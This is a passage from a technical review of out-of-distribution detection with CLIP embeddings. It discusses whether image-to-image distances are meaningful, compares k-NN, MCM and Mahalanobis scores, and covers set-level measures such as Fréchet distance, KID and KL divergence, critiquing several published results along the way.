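On everyday photographs, the pairing distance alone was hard to improve on, and adding neighbours with fixed weights made detection worse. Neighbours helped most with X-rays, where image-text similarity was unreliable. They also helped when the texts were plain class names. On CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, comparing an image's label with those of its neighbours gave 98.1%, against 92.2% for the pairing distance.

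Using a better encoder improved the results more than adding neighbour distances did. The X-ray figures come from a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and texts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a new model on the X-ray pairs, errors included, the score using the pairing distance alone rose from 64.1% to 76.5%. All of these tests concern label errors within one dataset, so they don't show how the method handles images or texts from outside it.

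### Wrong relations between the right objects

A mismatched caption may name the wrong animal, which is easy to catch, or it may name the right objects but get the relation between them wrong, such as by putting a dog to the left of a cat when the dog is on the right. Zhou and Xiang tested both kinds of error on COCO. They swapped the captions of two image-text pairs and checked whether the correct pairs had a higher total similarity than the swapped ones, a test on which guessing gives 50%.

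Correct image-text pairs had a higher ordinary CLIP cosine similarity than mismatched pairs at least 99.7% of the time when the captions described broadly different content. The rate was only 51.1% when both images contained the objects named and only left and right were reversed. It was 52.7% for above and below, and 76.3% for relative size.

Stored pairs would probably not help detect left-right reversals. Zhou and Xiang also trained a flexible similarity measure on the same frozen embeddings, which raised the result for above and below to 65.9%, but the result for left-right reversals remained at 49.0%. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to a scene and its mirror image, both have nearly the same neighbours.

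## Are distances between images meaningful in a model trained to match images with text?

A detector that scores a new image by its k-NN distance to stored images relies on CLIP placing similar images close together. CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so training never enforces this directly. Some researchers conclude that distances between CLIP's image embeddings are unreliable, and call the problem intra-modal misalignment. For this reason, Xu and colleagues designed InterNeg to avoid such distances. If these researchers are right, k-NN detectors and banks of test images are poorly suited to CLIP.

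### The circle argument

*SuS-X* (Udandarao, Gupta and Albanie, 2022) argued that image-to-text similarities do not determine image-to-image similarities. Suppose two images each have a cosine of 0.3 with the text "a cat", which is typical of a correct match in CLIP and puts each about 73° from the text. The images could coincide, or they could lie on opposite sides of the text, 145° apart, with a cosine of −0.82. The positions with a cosine of 0.3 to the text form a circle in three dimensions and a 510-dimensional sphere in CLIP's 512 dimensions.

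Mistretta and colleagues make the same argument about two captions that are equally far from an image. If the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the image to each caption is *r*, they say the distance between the captions can be anywhere from 0 to 2*r*. The true upper limit is 4*r* − 2*r*², which is larger when *r* is between 0 and 1. For *r* = 0.7 it is 1.82 instead of 1.4, so the image-to-text distance constrains the distance between the captions even less than they state.

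CLIP's real image embeddings are much closer together than this. In *IsoCLIP*, Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) found that cosine similarities between bird photographs clustered around 0.9 for pairs of the same species and 0.6 for pairs of different species. Distances between images are useful in practice only if differences within this narrow range reflect what the images show.

### How images affect one another during training

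Magistri and colleagues base their version of the argument on the gradient, which determines how training moves an embedding. Write *f* for an image's features before CLIP's final projection, *g* for a text's features, and *W*_I and *W*_T for the two projection matrices. The cosine similarity *s* between the image and the text then changes with *f* as follows:

$$
\frac{\partial s}{\partial f} = \frac{W_I^{\top}W_T\,g}{\|W_I f\|\,\|W_T g\|} \;-\; s\,\frac{W_I^{\top}W_I\,f}{\|W_I f\|^2} .
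$$

The first term pulls the image towards its text. The second involves only the image and comes from scaling its embedding to length 1. Mismatched texts contribute terms of the same form that push the image away from them. No term pulls one image directly towards another, and Magistri and colleagues conclude that training does nothing to align images with one another.

That conclusion is too strong, because training can relate images to one another through their captions. Suppose two photographs have the captions "a husky in the snow" and "a sledge dog in winter". If CLIP's text encoder places the captions close together, training pulls the photographs towards the same region.

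Ordinary classifiers are trained with a cross-entropy loss, which compares each image with one weight vector per class and never with another image. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, k-NN still detected many OOD images using features from these classifiers, though fewer than with features from a loss that compares images directly. Comparing images directly during training therefore seems to help a lot, but distances can carry information without it.

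### Converting images into texts

Mistretta and colleagues tested the hypothesis with image retrieval, in which a system ranks a collection of images by similarity to a query image. They scored the rankings by mean average precision (mAP). At each correct image in a ranking, precision is the share of images up to and including that one that are correct. The average precision for a query is the mean of these shares. If the correct images are at ranks 1 and 4, it is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all queries.

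They ran each search twice, once with the query's own image embedding and once with a text embedding made from it by modality inversion, the technique that InterNeg later borrowed. The stored images kept their original embeddings, so the second search compared text embeddings with image embeddings. Averaged over 15 datasets, mAP rose from 39.2% to 41.2% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 52.0% to 55.3% for CLIP ViT-L/14. When they converted captions into image embeddings to find other captions of the same photograph, mAP for ViT-B/32 rose from 37.7% to 40.6%. On satellite photographs, however, conversion lowered mAP for all four CLIP models.

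Mistretta and colleagues point out that a converted embedding cannot contain more information about the image than the original, and conclude that the improvement must come from comparing texts with images. But conversion could also improve retrieval by removing details that are irrelevant to the task.

As a check, they used the same converted embeddings to classify images by class name, which replaces an image-to-text comparison with a text-to-text one. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.4% for ViT-B/32, so conversion does not improve embeddings for every purpose. It may still improve retrieval by removing irrelevant details. In classification, the class names already direct the comparison towards the class, so conversion has little irrelevant detail to suppress and can lose useful information.

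The effect of longer optimisation is also ambiguous. With four trainable word vectors, retrieval on a set of car photographs was best after 17 steps. With more steps, the converted embedding approached the original image embedding and the advantage disappeared. Mistretta and colleagues emphasise that the early embedding was more like a text, but it was also a less accurate copy of the image.

### Does the benefit grow with the modality gap?

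Mistretta and colleagues report that conversion helps more in models with a larger modality gap. They compared CLIP with SLIP, whose training also compares images with one another, and with versions of CLIP they fine-tuned at two temperatures. The table gives mAP as a percentage, averaged over five datasets for the fine-tuned models and 15 for the others.

| Model | Gap | Original query | Converted query | Change |
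|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned at temperature 1 | 0.007 | 27.0 | 24.2 | −2.8 |
| SLIP ViT-L/16 | 0.49 | 36.7 | 37.1 | +0.4 |
| SLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.57 | 35.1 | 35.3 | +0.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.82 | 39.2 | 41.2 | +2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.82 | 52.0 | 55.3 | +3.3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned at temperature 0.01 | 0.88 | 39.3 | 40.2 | +0.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 1.05 | 55.5 | 58.3 | +2.8 |

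The described pattern broadly holds, but only loosely. Conversion improved the original ViT-B/32 by 1.7 points on the five datasets used for the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning at 0.01 halved this benefit, even though the gap grew slightly.

Closing the gap also did not improve distances between images. Retrieval with the original queries was 12 points worse after fine-tuning at a temperature of 1 than at 0.01. Conversion lost its advantage once the gap was closed, but the embeddings had also become worse overall, so this is only weak evidence that the gap had been harming distances between images.

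The SLIP results are more suggestive, because SLIP is trained with the image-to-image objective that CLIP lacks, and conversion barely helps it. But the SLIP models seem to differ from CLIP in more than the loss. On car photographs, SLIP ViT-B/16 had an mAP of 4.9%, compared with 24.6% for CLIP ViT-B/32.

### Fixing an image's position with many texts

In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) reject the circle argument because it uses an image's similarity to only one text. Similarities to several texts can together determine the image's position.

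In a two-dimensional example, "cat" is at (1, 0) and "sofa" is at (0.6, 0.8). Two images each have a cosine of 0.8 with "cat", so each must be at (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6). If the first has a cosine of 0.96 with "sofa" and the second a cosine of 0, the first is at (0.8, 0.6) and the second at (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine with each other is therefore 0.28. The images are far apart because only one shows a sofa.

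The general case works the same way. Choose *d* texts as anchors, where *d* is the number of dimensions, and put their embeddings in the rows of a matrix *T*. The image's similarities to the anchors form a vector *s*, and

$$
s = T u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = T^{-1}s .
$$

Once every image embedding *u* is known, so is every image-to-image similarity.

*T* has an inverse only if its rows, the anchors, are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Herzog and Wang state that *T* has an inverse because its rows are distinct vectors of length 1, but that condition is not enough. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) are distinct and have length 1, but their third coordinates are all 0. Images at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) therefore match in their similarity to every anchor, although their cosine with each other is −0.28.

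The mistake is easy to repair for CLIP. Its training set has hundreds of millions of captions, and 512 of them are almost certainly independent. But anchors move during training, so Herzog and Wang give a second derivation that doesn't treat them as fixed. It starts from the whole table of image-to-text similarities and recovers the image embeddings up to an unknown matrix. Every image embedding has length 1, which gives one equation per image. With 512 dimensions, there are 131,328 unknowns, far fewer than the 400 million equations from CLIP's training images.

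Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution either. For example, several solutions would fit if every image had the same cosine with the average image. These cosines vary across real images, so the similarities probably do determine the distances. The circle argument therefore fails when all the texts are considered together.

### Why a determined distance may still be a poor one

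The linear system shows that image-to-text similarities determine image-to-image distances, but this does not guarantee that the distances are useful for detecting new classes. A network with random weights also assigns a definite distance to every pair of images. How well the distances reflect image content depends on how the system combines the similarities.

The system can magnify tiny differences in similarity. If the third anchor in the example is tilted slightly, so that its third coordinate is 0.001, the anchors become independent and *T* has an inverse. The two images are still as far apart as before, but their similarities to this anchor differ by only 0.0016, and their similarities to the other two are identical. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.0016 changes the ratio between the probabilities of the two images by about 17%. Training would therefore do little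 to correct an error of that size, even if the error put an image on the wrong side.

For two images with similarities *s* and *s*′, the squared distance between their embeddings is

$$
\|u-u'\|^2 = (s-s')^{\top}(TT^{\top})^{-1}(s-s') .
$$

This has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix in the middle gives a large weight to combinations of similarities that hardly vary across image directions. If those combinations are mostly noise, the distance will be noisy too.

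*SuS-X* compares the similarities themselves. It turns each image's similarities to the class names into probabilities and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Without the conversion to probabilities, this would amount to using the squared distance

$$
\|s-s'\|^2 = (u-u')^{\top}T^{\top}T\,(u-u') .
$$

Directions in which the class names vary a lot then count for more. Both approaches use the same embeddings but weight the directions differently, so CLIP's image distances are good only if ordinary cosine similarity happens to weight those directions well.

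Avoiding image-to-image distances has not given a clear advantage in classification. Herzog and Wang compared methods that avoid these distances, including the one from *SuS-X*, with simple classifiers that use image embeddings directly. Each method used a few labelled images per class from 11 datasets. The methods that avoid these distances did not beat linear discriminant analysis, which models the classes as Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix.

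### Controls with other image encoders

Mistretta and colleagues gave a simple demonstration of poor image-to-image retrieval using 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats. They removed the images that CLIP ViT-B/32 matched with the wrong text, so that the text "a photo of a dog" ranked every dog above every cat. With dog photographs as queries, however, mean average precision (mAP) was only 83.1%. When they counted as many top results as there were dogs, more than a quarter were cats. If the lack of an image-to-image training objective causes this poor retrieval, encoders that have such an objective should do better.

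Herzog and Wang repeated the test with other encoders, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on images without text. CLIP reached an mAP of 99.3% with a text query, which DINOv2 and DINOv3 cannot take. The table gives mAP with a photograph as the query, and image classification accuracy with 16 labelled examples per class and with one.

| Encoder | Retrieval from an image (mAP) | Accuracy, 16 examples | Accuracy, one example |
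|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.1 | 99.7 | 84.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 81.8 | 97.3 | 76.2 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 84.3 | 97.8 | 80.2 |

CLIP did best, so an mAP in the eighties on this dataset need not be due to the lack of an image-to-image objective. The comparison does not rule out that CLIP would benefit from such an objective, because the encoders also differ in training data, and DINOv3 differs in size.

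Herzog and Wang also compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, which adds an image-to-image objective. In both models, similarities between images of the same class overlapped with those between images of different classes, and images were more similar to one another than to texts. Earlier researchers had treated these patterns as signs of misalignment, but the two models showed them to almost the same degree. On 13 retrieval datasets, mAP was 57.2% for SigLIP and 58.6% for SigLIP 2. This difference is small, and the models differ in more than the added objective.

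The similarity patterns are poor diagnostics in any case. Herzog and Wang shifted all the cosines between images by removing or restoring a component common to every image, and performance did not change significantly. A k-NN detector's AUROC depends on the order of the distances, so a uniform shift in similarities would not affect it.

In one comparison, each new image was assigned to the class with the nearest average embedding, computed from a few labelled images per class. With 16 images per class, mean accuracy over 11 datasets was 73.5% for the original CLIP, 82.5% for SigLIP and 78.2% for DINOv2. Training on image-text pairs alone can therefore produce good image distances, as it did for SigLIP, but CLIP trailed DINOv2 at every number of labelled images per class.

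Herzog and Wang show that several results previously cited as evidence for misalignment have other possible causes. They accept that their experiments do not disprove misalignment.

### Resemblances that the labels ignore

Herzog and Wang propose that the cause is ambiguity in the task. A photograph of a dog on a sofa resembles photographs of other dogs, but it also resembles one of a cat on the same sofa. If the only labels are "dog" and "cat", the second resemblance counts as an error, even though a general-purpose encoder should capture it. A text query such as "a photo of a dog" removes the ambiguity by naming the property that matters.

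To see the effect on OOD detection, suppose each embedding has a class part and a scene part. A matching class adds 0.4 to the cosine between two embeddings, a matching scene adds 0.6, and mismatches add nothing. The reference set contains a dog on a sofa and a cat on a sofa, and foxes are an unknown class.

| New image | Highest cosine, whole embedding | Highest cosine, class part only |
|---|---|---|
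| Dog on a beach (ID) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Fox on a sofa (OOD) | 0.6 | 0 |

When the whole embedding is compared, the fox looks more familiar than the dog. Comparing only the class part correctly makes the dog look more familiar. Adding a photograph of any dog on a beach to the reference set raises the dog's highest cosine to 1, so a varied reference set can also compensate for irrelevant resemblances.

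For the same reason, mAP can make embeddings look worse for k-NN than they are. Average precision counts every correct image, including dogs in settings unlike the query's, while a k-NN detector needs only a few close neighbours. In Magistri and colleagues' retrieval test on pet breeds, CLIP ViT-B/16 had an mAP of only 36.3%, but its accuracy was 84.2% when they assigned each image to the breed with the nearest average embedding.

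### Two ways to remove directions

Herzog and Wang tested their explanation by keeping only the directions in which class names differ. They embedded "a photo of a" followed by each ImageNet class name and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these texts varied most. They kept half of the directions, projected the images onto them and compared the images with each other using cosine similarity.

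Magistri and colleagues also remove directions, but choose them using CLIP's weights. They multiply the two projection matrices to get *W*_Iᵀ*W*_T, which relates text features to image features, and measure how strongly it stretches each direction. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the stretching was similar across a broad middle range of directions and changed sharply among roughly the first and last 50. They regard the middle directions as shared between images and texts, and discard those at the two ends, which they regard as specific to one modality.

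Both teams tested CLIP on 12 of the same retrieval datasets. The table gives the average mAP over these, as a percentage.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings, Magistri and colleagues | 42.4 | 55.3 |
| Original embeddings, Herzog and Wang | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Query converted into a text | 44.5 | 58.6 |
| Directions chosen from CLIP's weights | 46.6 | 61.5 |
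| Directions chosen from class names | 50.7 | 62.9 |

Both projections beat converting the image into a text, so comparing images with images is not a handicap in itself, as long as the comparison uses suitable directions. The projections are also much faster. Magistri and colleagues measured nearly two seconds to convert and encode one image, compared with 11 milliseconds or less for their own method.

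Projecting onto class-name directions also helped models whose training included comparisons between images. It raised mAP by 5.6 points for SigLIP, 5.8 for SigLIP 2 and 3.8 for SLIP ViT-B/16, which conversion into a text had hardly helped. These models' embeddings evidently still reflect similarities that are irrelevant to the labels, so directions still need to be chosen even when training includes an image-to-image objective.

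Herzog and Wang then tried tasks for which the main object should be irrelevant. On photographs of street traffic, projecting CLIP ViT-L/14's embeddings lowered mAP by 2.3 points when the labels described the weather and by 1.0 point when they described the time of day. The discarded directions must have contained some information about weather and light, because removing only misalignment should not have harmed these tasks.

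Ambiguity does not explain every improvement. Herzog and Wang describe two of the 12 datasets, which show landmarks in Oxford and Paris, as designed for unambiguous retrieval. The projection still raised ViT-B/32's mAP by 9.0 points on the Oxford set and 6.9 on the Paris set. Magistri and colleagues found that a few directions dominate the cosine between images. Removing them lets other directions contribute more, which may help explain these gains. They also found that skipping CLIP's final projection raised ViT-B/16's mAP from 46.3% to 48.4%, which suggests that this layer distorts image distances somewhat. Their own method reached 52.8%.

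That result does not establish that the removed directions were specific to one modality. Magistri and colleagues chose how many to remove by testing retrieval on Caltech101, a set of photographs labelled by object. Their choice therefore also favoured keeping directions that help with object labels, as Herzog and Wang's does by design. Testing their projection on weather and time of day would help to show whether it removes directions specific to one modality or just those that don't help with object labels.

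Either projection involves a trade-off for an OOD detector. Removing directions that record weather, lighting or background should reduce false alarms when familiar classes appear in new conditions. But an unknown class may differ from the known ones mainly in a direction that the projection removes. Magistri and colleagues' projection also worsens text-to-image search, so a detector that combines image distances with class names should keep the original embeddings to compare images with text.

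### Evidence from OOD detection

Retrieval results are only indirect evidence about detection. Adaloglou and colleagues tested detection directly in 2023, before SigLIP 2 appeared. They compared 25 image encoders without further training, scoring each new image by its cosine similarity to the nearest stored image, which is k-NN detection with k = 1.

The largest CLIP models were the best detectors. With ImageNet as ID data, CLIP ViT-G did better than encoders trained on ImageNet's own labels. Among CLIP models, those with more accurate nearest-neighbour classification also detected OOD images better, and a linear fit between this accuracy and AUROC explained at least 92% of the variation in AUROC on each of four benchmarks. Nearest neighbours would not predict classes well if distances between images were arbitrary.

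Adaloglou and colleagues also compared CLIP ViT-G detectors that use different information about the known classes. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, with the ID dataset named first. ImageNet-O contains images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

| Score | What it uses | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ImageNet / ImageNet-O | ImageNet / NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | Images without labels | 87.6 | 98.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
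| MCM | Class names, no images | 94.2 | 97.3 | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| Mahalanobis | Images with labels | 73.1 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Images with labels | 96.3 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 89.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis after training a linear layer | Images without labels, class names | 97.1 | 98.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 |

Comparing 1-NN with MCM is the fairest way to judge image distances against image-to-text distances, because neither method uses labelled images. They performed almost equally well with ImageNet as ID data, and 1-NN did slightly better with CIFAR-10. MCM was clearly better only with CIFAR-100, where it led by 6.6 points. A larger k might have narrowed that gap, because it would have made the nearest-neighbour method less sensitive to unusual stored images.

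The relative Mahalanobis score uses no text and beat MCM on all four benchmarks, partly because it uses labels. But the plain Mahalanobis score uses the same labels and embeddings, and it did 23 points worse than the relative score on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contained the information needed to separate these datasets, and the choice of distance determined how much of it the detector used. One would expect this if irrelevant directions are the main problem.

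CLIP can supply the labels instead of people. In the last row of the table, the labels come from CLIP's matches between images and class names, and the relative Mahalanobis score uses the outputs of a linear layer trained on those labels. This score came within a point of the score with true labels on all four benchmarks, and beat it on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Text can therefore help find the relevant directions even when the final comparison is between images.

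Results from one very large model may not apply to smaller ones. Adaloglou and colleagues found that, for encoders of the smaller ViT-B size, the best type of training depended on the benchmark. In Jia and Wang's more recent test, k-NN did worse than MCM with SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 has an image-to-image objective, so the lack of one cannot explain this result.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

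The comparisons so far use models that differ in several ways. A decisive experiment would train pairs of models from scratch on the same image-text pairs, with the same architecture, number of training steps and starting weights. One model in each pair would use CLIP's loss alone, and the other would add an image-to-image loss. Repeating this with different starting weights for each pair would show how much the results vary by chance.

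Researchers would then measure the AUROC of a k-NN detector and of MCM for every model, using OOD images whose classes are absent from the ID data. The extra loss might improve the whole encoder, so MCM would serve as a check on general quality. If misalignment is the main problem, adding the loss should improve k-NN much more than MCM, and projecting the embeddings should help much less in models trained with the loss. If ambiguity is the main problem, projection should help about equally with or without the loss.

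The same photographs would also need two sets of labels, such as the animal shown and the setting. If ambiguity is the cause, projecting the embeddings onto the directions in which animal names differ should improve detection of unknown animals and worsen detection of unknown settings. SLIP's image-to-image loss brings together the embeddings of two altered copies of one photograph, which trains the encoder to ignore the alterations but not to place two different huskies close together. A failure of SLIP's loss alone would not show that image-to-image training is unnecessary, so a second version of the experiment should bring together different photographs with similar captions.

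## How the separation between distributions is measured

Separation between ID and OOD images can mean that the two sets of embeddings differ as wholes, or that a score distinguishes individual ID images from OOD ones. A hospital checking whether this month's scans differ from last year's needs to compare sets, while a system that accepts or rejects each scan needs a score for individual images. Two sets can differ a great deal without any single input standing out, and some popular measures show no difference between sets that a detector could partly separate.

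### Four ways to compare two sets of embeddings

Let *X* be a set of *n*_X ID embeddings and *Y* a set of *n*_Y OOD embeddings. The Fréchet distance treats each set as a Gaussian and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

$$
d_F^2 = \|\mu_X-\mu_Y\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_X+\Sigma_Y-2\bigl(\Sigma_X^{1/2}\Sigma_Y\Sigma_X^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr).
$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to (μ_X − μ_Y)² + (σ_X − σ_Y)², where σ is the standard deviation. The formula depends only on the means and covariances, so other differences between the distributions don't affect it.

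Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel *k*(*u*, *v*), a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. It compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

$$
\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).
$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. The kernel determines which differences the measure can detect. A Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly with distance, can detect any difference given enough data. The kernel Inception distance (KID) uses (*u*·*v*/*d* + 1)³, where *d* is the number of coordinates, so it can detect only differences in mean, spread and skew.

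KID detects even less with CLIP embeddings. They have length 1, so with 512 coordinates *u*·*v*/*d* is never more than 0.002, and the kernel (*u*·*v*/*d* + 1)³ is almost exactly 1 + 3*u*·*v*/512. KID is then about 3/512 of the squared distance between the two means, and other differences between the distributions barely affect it.

Schilling (1986) and Henze (1988) studied a test that counts neighbours. It pools the two sets, finds the k nearest neighbours of every point, and computes the share of those neighbours that come from the point's own set:

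$$
T = \frac{1}{k\,(n_X+n_Y)}\sum_{i}\bigl(\text{number of the } k \text{ neighbours of point } i \text{ from its own set}\bigr).
$$

For two equally large sets from the same distribution, *T* is about a half. To check whether a higher value could be due to chance, one can shuffle the set labels many times and recompute *T* each time.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009) estimate it from k-NN distances. For OOD data relative to ID data, the estimate is

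$$
\hat D(Y\,\|\,X) = \frac{s}{n_Y}\sum_{i=1}^{n_Y}\log\frac{r_X(y_i)}{r_Y(y_i)} + \log\frac{n_X}{n_Y-1}.
$$

Here *r*_X(*y*) is the distance from an OOD embedding to its k-th nearest ID embedding, *r*_Y(*y*) is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other OOD embeddings, and *s* is the number of dimensions (511 for the surface of CLIP's sphere). The formula comes from using the k-NN density estimate for both densities, which makes the constants cancel. The numerator *r*_X(*y*) is the score of a k-NN detector. The detector cannot compute the denominator because it receives one input at a time and has no set of OOD examples.

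### When the sets differ but the inputs do not stand out

Suppose ID data lie on a line in two equal clusters, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. One OOD set lies entirely inside the right-hand cluster, with the same centre and spread. Another OOD set is a single Gaussian centred at 0 with a variance of 26, the same as that of the ID data as a whole. All sets are large and equal in size.

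| Measure | OOD set inside one cluster | Broad OOD set |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Fréchet distance | 41.8 | 0 |
| Squared MMD with KID's kernel | 19,675 | 0 |
| Neighbours from the same set | 67% | 71% |
| KL divergence of OOD from ID | 0.69 | 3.71 |
| FPR95 of a k-NN detector | 95% | 38% |

For the OOD set inside one cluster, the squared Fréchet distance is 5² + (5.1 − 1)² = 41.8. The neighbour test also shows a clear difference. The right-hand cluster holds twice as many OOD points as ID points, so two thirds of an OOD point's neighbours are OOD. An ID point's neighbours are one-third ID in that cluster and all ID in the left-hand cluster. Averaged over all points, the share of neighbours from the same set is two thirds, far above a half.

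A k-NN detector is nevertheless useless here. Every OOD point has ID points all around it, so the detector accepts 95% of them, the same share as for ID data. The KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, because the ID density in that cluster is half the OOD density. This difference in density would make the k-th ID neighbour about twice as far away as the k-th OOD neighbour on a line, but only 0.14% further away in 511 dimensions.

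The broad OOD set matches the ID data in mean, variance and skew, so the Fréchet distance and KID are both zero. But most of its points fall between or beyond the clusters, where ID examples are scarce, and a k-NN detector catches 62% of them. The KL divergence agrees best with the detector's results in this example, as expected, because it uses the same distances.

Sample size also affects the two kinds of measurement differently. With a million images in each set, a slight change in image compression could produce a highly significant result in a two-sample test. More images make AUROC more precise but do not raise it. Set comparisons are still valuable for monitoring. If one of a hospital's two scanners stops sending images, every scan that arrives is still in-distribution and a detector flags nothing, but a comparison of sets would reveal that half the usual data are missing.

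### Grouping OOD datasets by distance in CLIP space

Set-level distances can help to sort benchmark datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD without relying on a person's judgement. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, did this with four distances between CLIP embeddings. Two are the Fréchet distance and KID. The other two take the known classes into account and average over individual images. For an image *u*, they are

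$$
d_{\text{mean}}(u) = 1-\max_c u\cdot p_c
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
d_{\text{name}}(u) = 1-\max_c u\cdot v_c ,
$$

where *p*_c is the mean image embedding of class *c* and *v*_c is the embedding of its name, averaged over 80 phrases, both scaled to length 1.

They put the four distances on a common scale and used k-means to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. The table shows some of the distances with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The top row, for CIFAR-10's own test images, gives a baseline.

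| Dataset | Fréchet | KID | To class mean | To class name | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.003 | 0.0000 | 0.63 | 0.72 | ID |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.159 | 0.0002 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Near |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.323 | 0.0009 | 0.93 | 0.81 | Near |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.513 | 0.0015 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Mid |
| House numbers | 0.701 | 0.0020 | 0.86 | 0.77 | Mid |
| Textures | 0.670 | 0.0020 | 1.06 | 0.82 | Far |
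| Places365 | 0.638 | 0.0021 | 1.15 | 0.83 | Far |

The house-number images have the largest Fréchet distance from CIFAR-10 as a set, but individually they lie closer to a class mean than the Tiny ImageNet photographs do, even though Tiny ImageNet is in the near group. A detector that compares each image with class means might therefore detect the house numbers less reliably than the Tiny ImageNet photographs.

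The formula cannot have produced the reported distances to class means. Under it, a distance of 1.15 would require a negative cosine, and even the ID images would have a cosine of only 0.37 with their own class means, whereas CLIP's image embeddings usually lie much closer together. The values would make sense as angles in radians, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call the distance "angular" at one point. Angles would rank individual images in the same order as the formula.

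The grouping depends on the ID data. With Tiny ImageNet as ID data, the house numbers are alone in the far group, Textures and Places365 are in the middle group, and the LSUN scenes are in the near group. The order of the datasets was largely the same across three sizes of CLIP encoder, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for every distance except the one to class names. For that distance the correlation fell as low as −0.33, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier advise against using it alone.

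The evidence for exactly three groups is weaker. The silhouette, a standard measure of how well clusters are separated, averaged 0.46 for three groups and 0.45 for two, and the same procedure produced two groups on ImageNet.

### Which scores win in each group

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on image classifiers, using CLIP only to group the datasets. The classifiers were a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT. The in-distribution datasets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The scores included NNGuide, which is related to k-NN, but not plain k-NN.

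The main measure for comparing the detection scores was AUGRC, the share of inputs that a system wrongly accepts, averaged over all thresholds. For a fixed classifier and a fixed mix of inputs, AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC. In each setting, a statistical test was used to find the group of scores that could not be distinguished from the best.

| Group of OOD data | Frequent winners, VGG-13 | Frequent winners, ViT |
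|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, highest class score, NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, Energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

CTM is the highest cosine between an input's features and any class's weight vector in the classifier. fDBD measures how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, relative to their distance from the ID mean. Reconstruction error and Residual measure how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID data vary, and ViM adds Energy to the residual. pNML estimates how much the prediction could change if the last layer were updated on the input.

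For VGG-13, they attribute the change from near to far out-of-distribution data to the length of the feature vectors. Energy and the highest class score grow with that length, so an unusual image with a very long feature vector can receive a high confidence score. CTM avoids this because it depends only on the vector's direction. The explanation agrees with Müller and Hein's finding that uneven feature lengths make the Mahalanobis score perform worse.

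Splitting the OOD data into three groups gives clearer results than the usual two. For the ViT on CIFAR-100, a two-way split leaves eight scores tied on far-OOD data, while a three-way split leaves one winner in the middle group and two in the far group. But the groups are small, and with Tiny ImageNet as ID data the far group is a single dataset, so a "far-OOD" winner there is only the score that works best on house numbers. The tests also don't correct for the large number of comparisons. A standard correction keeps every winner but raises the average number of scores tied for first from 2.8 to 5.0.

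The best scores depend on the classifier as well as the distance, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict them from the classifier alone. They took eight measurements of how tightly the classifier's features cluster by class and how well the features line up with its weights. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks, then used it to choose about 8 of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18 network in a set. The table gives the average gap in AUGRC between the best score chosen and the best one available (lower is better).

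| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTM for every network | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random list of the same length | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted list | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted list beats CTM by a wide margin, but so does a random list, because the best of eight scores has an advantage over any single one. The predictor still helps when compared with the random list, which is a fairer baseline, but it did no better on ImageNet classifiers and fine-tuned ViTs.

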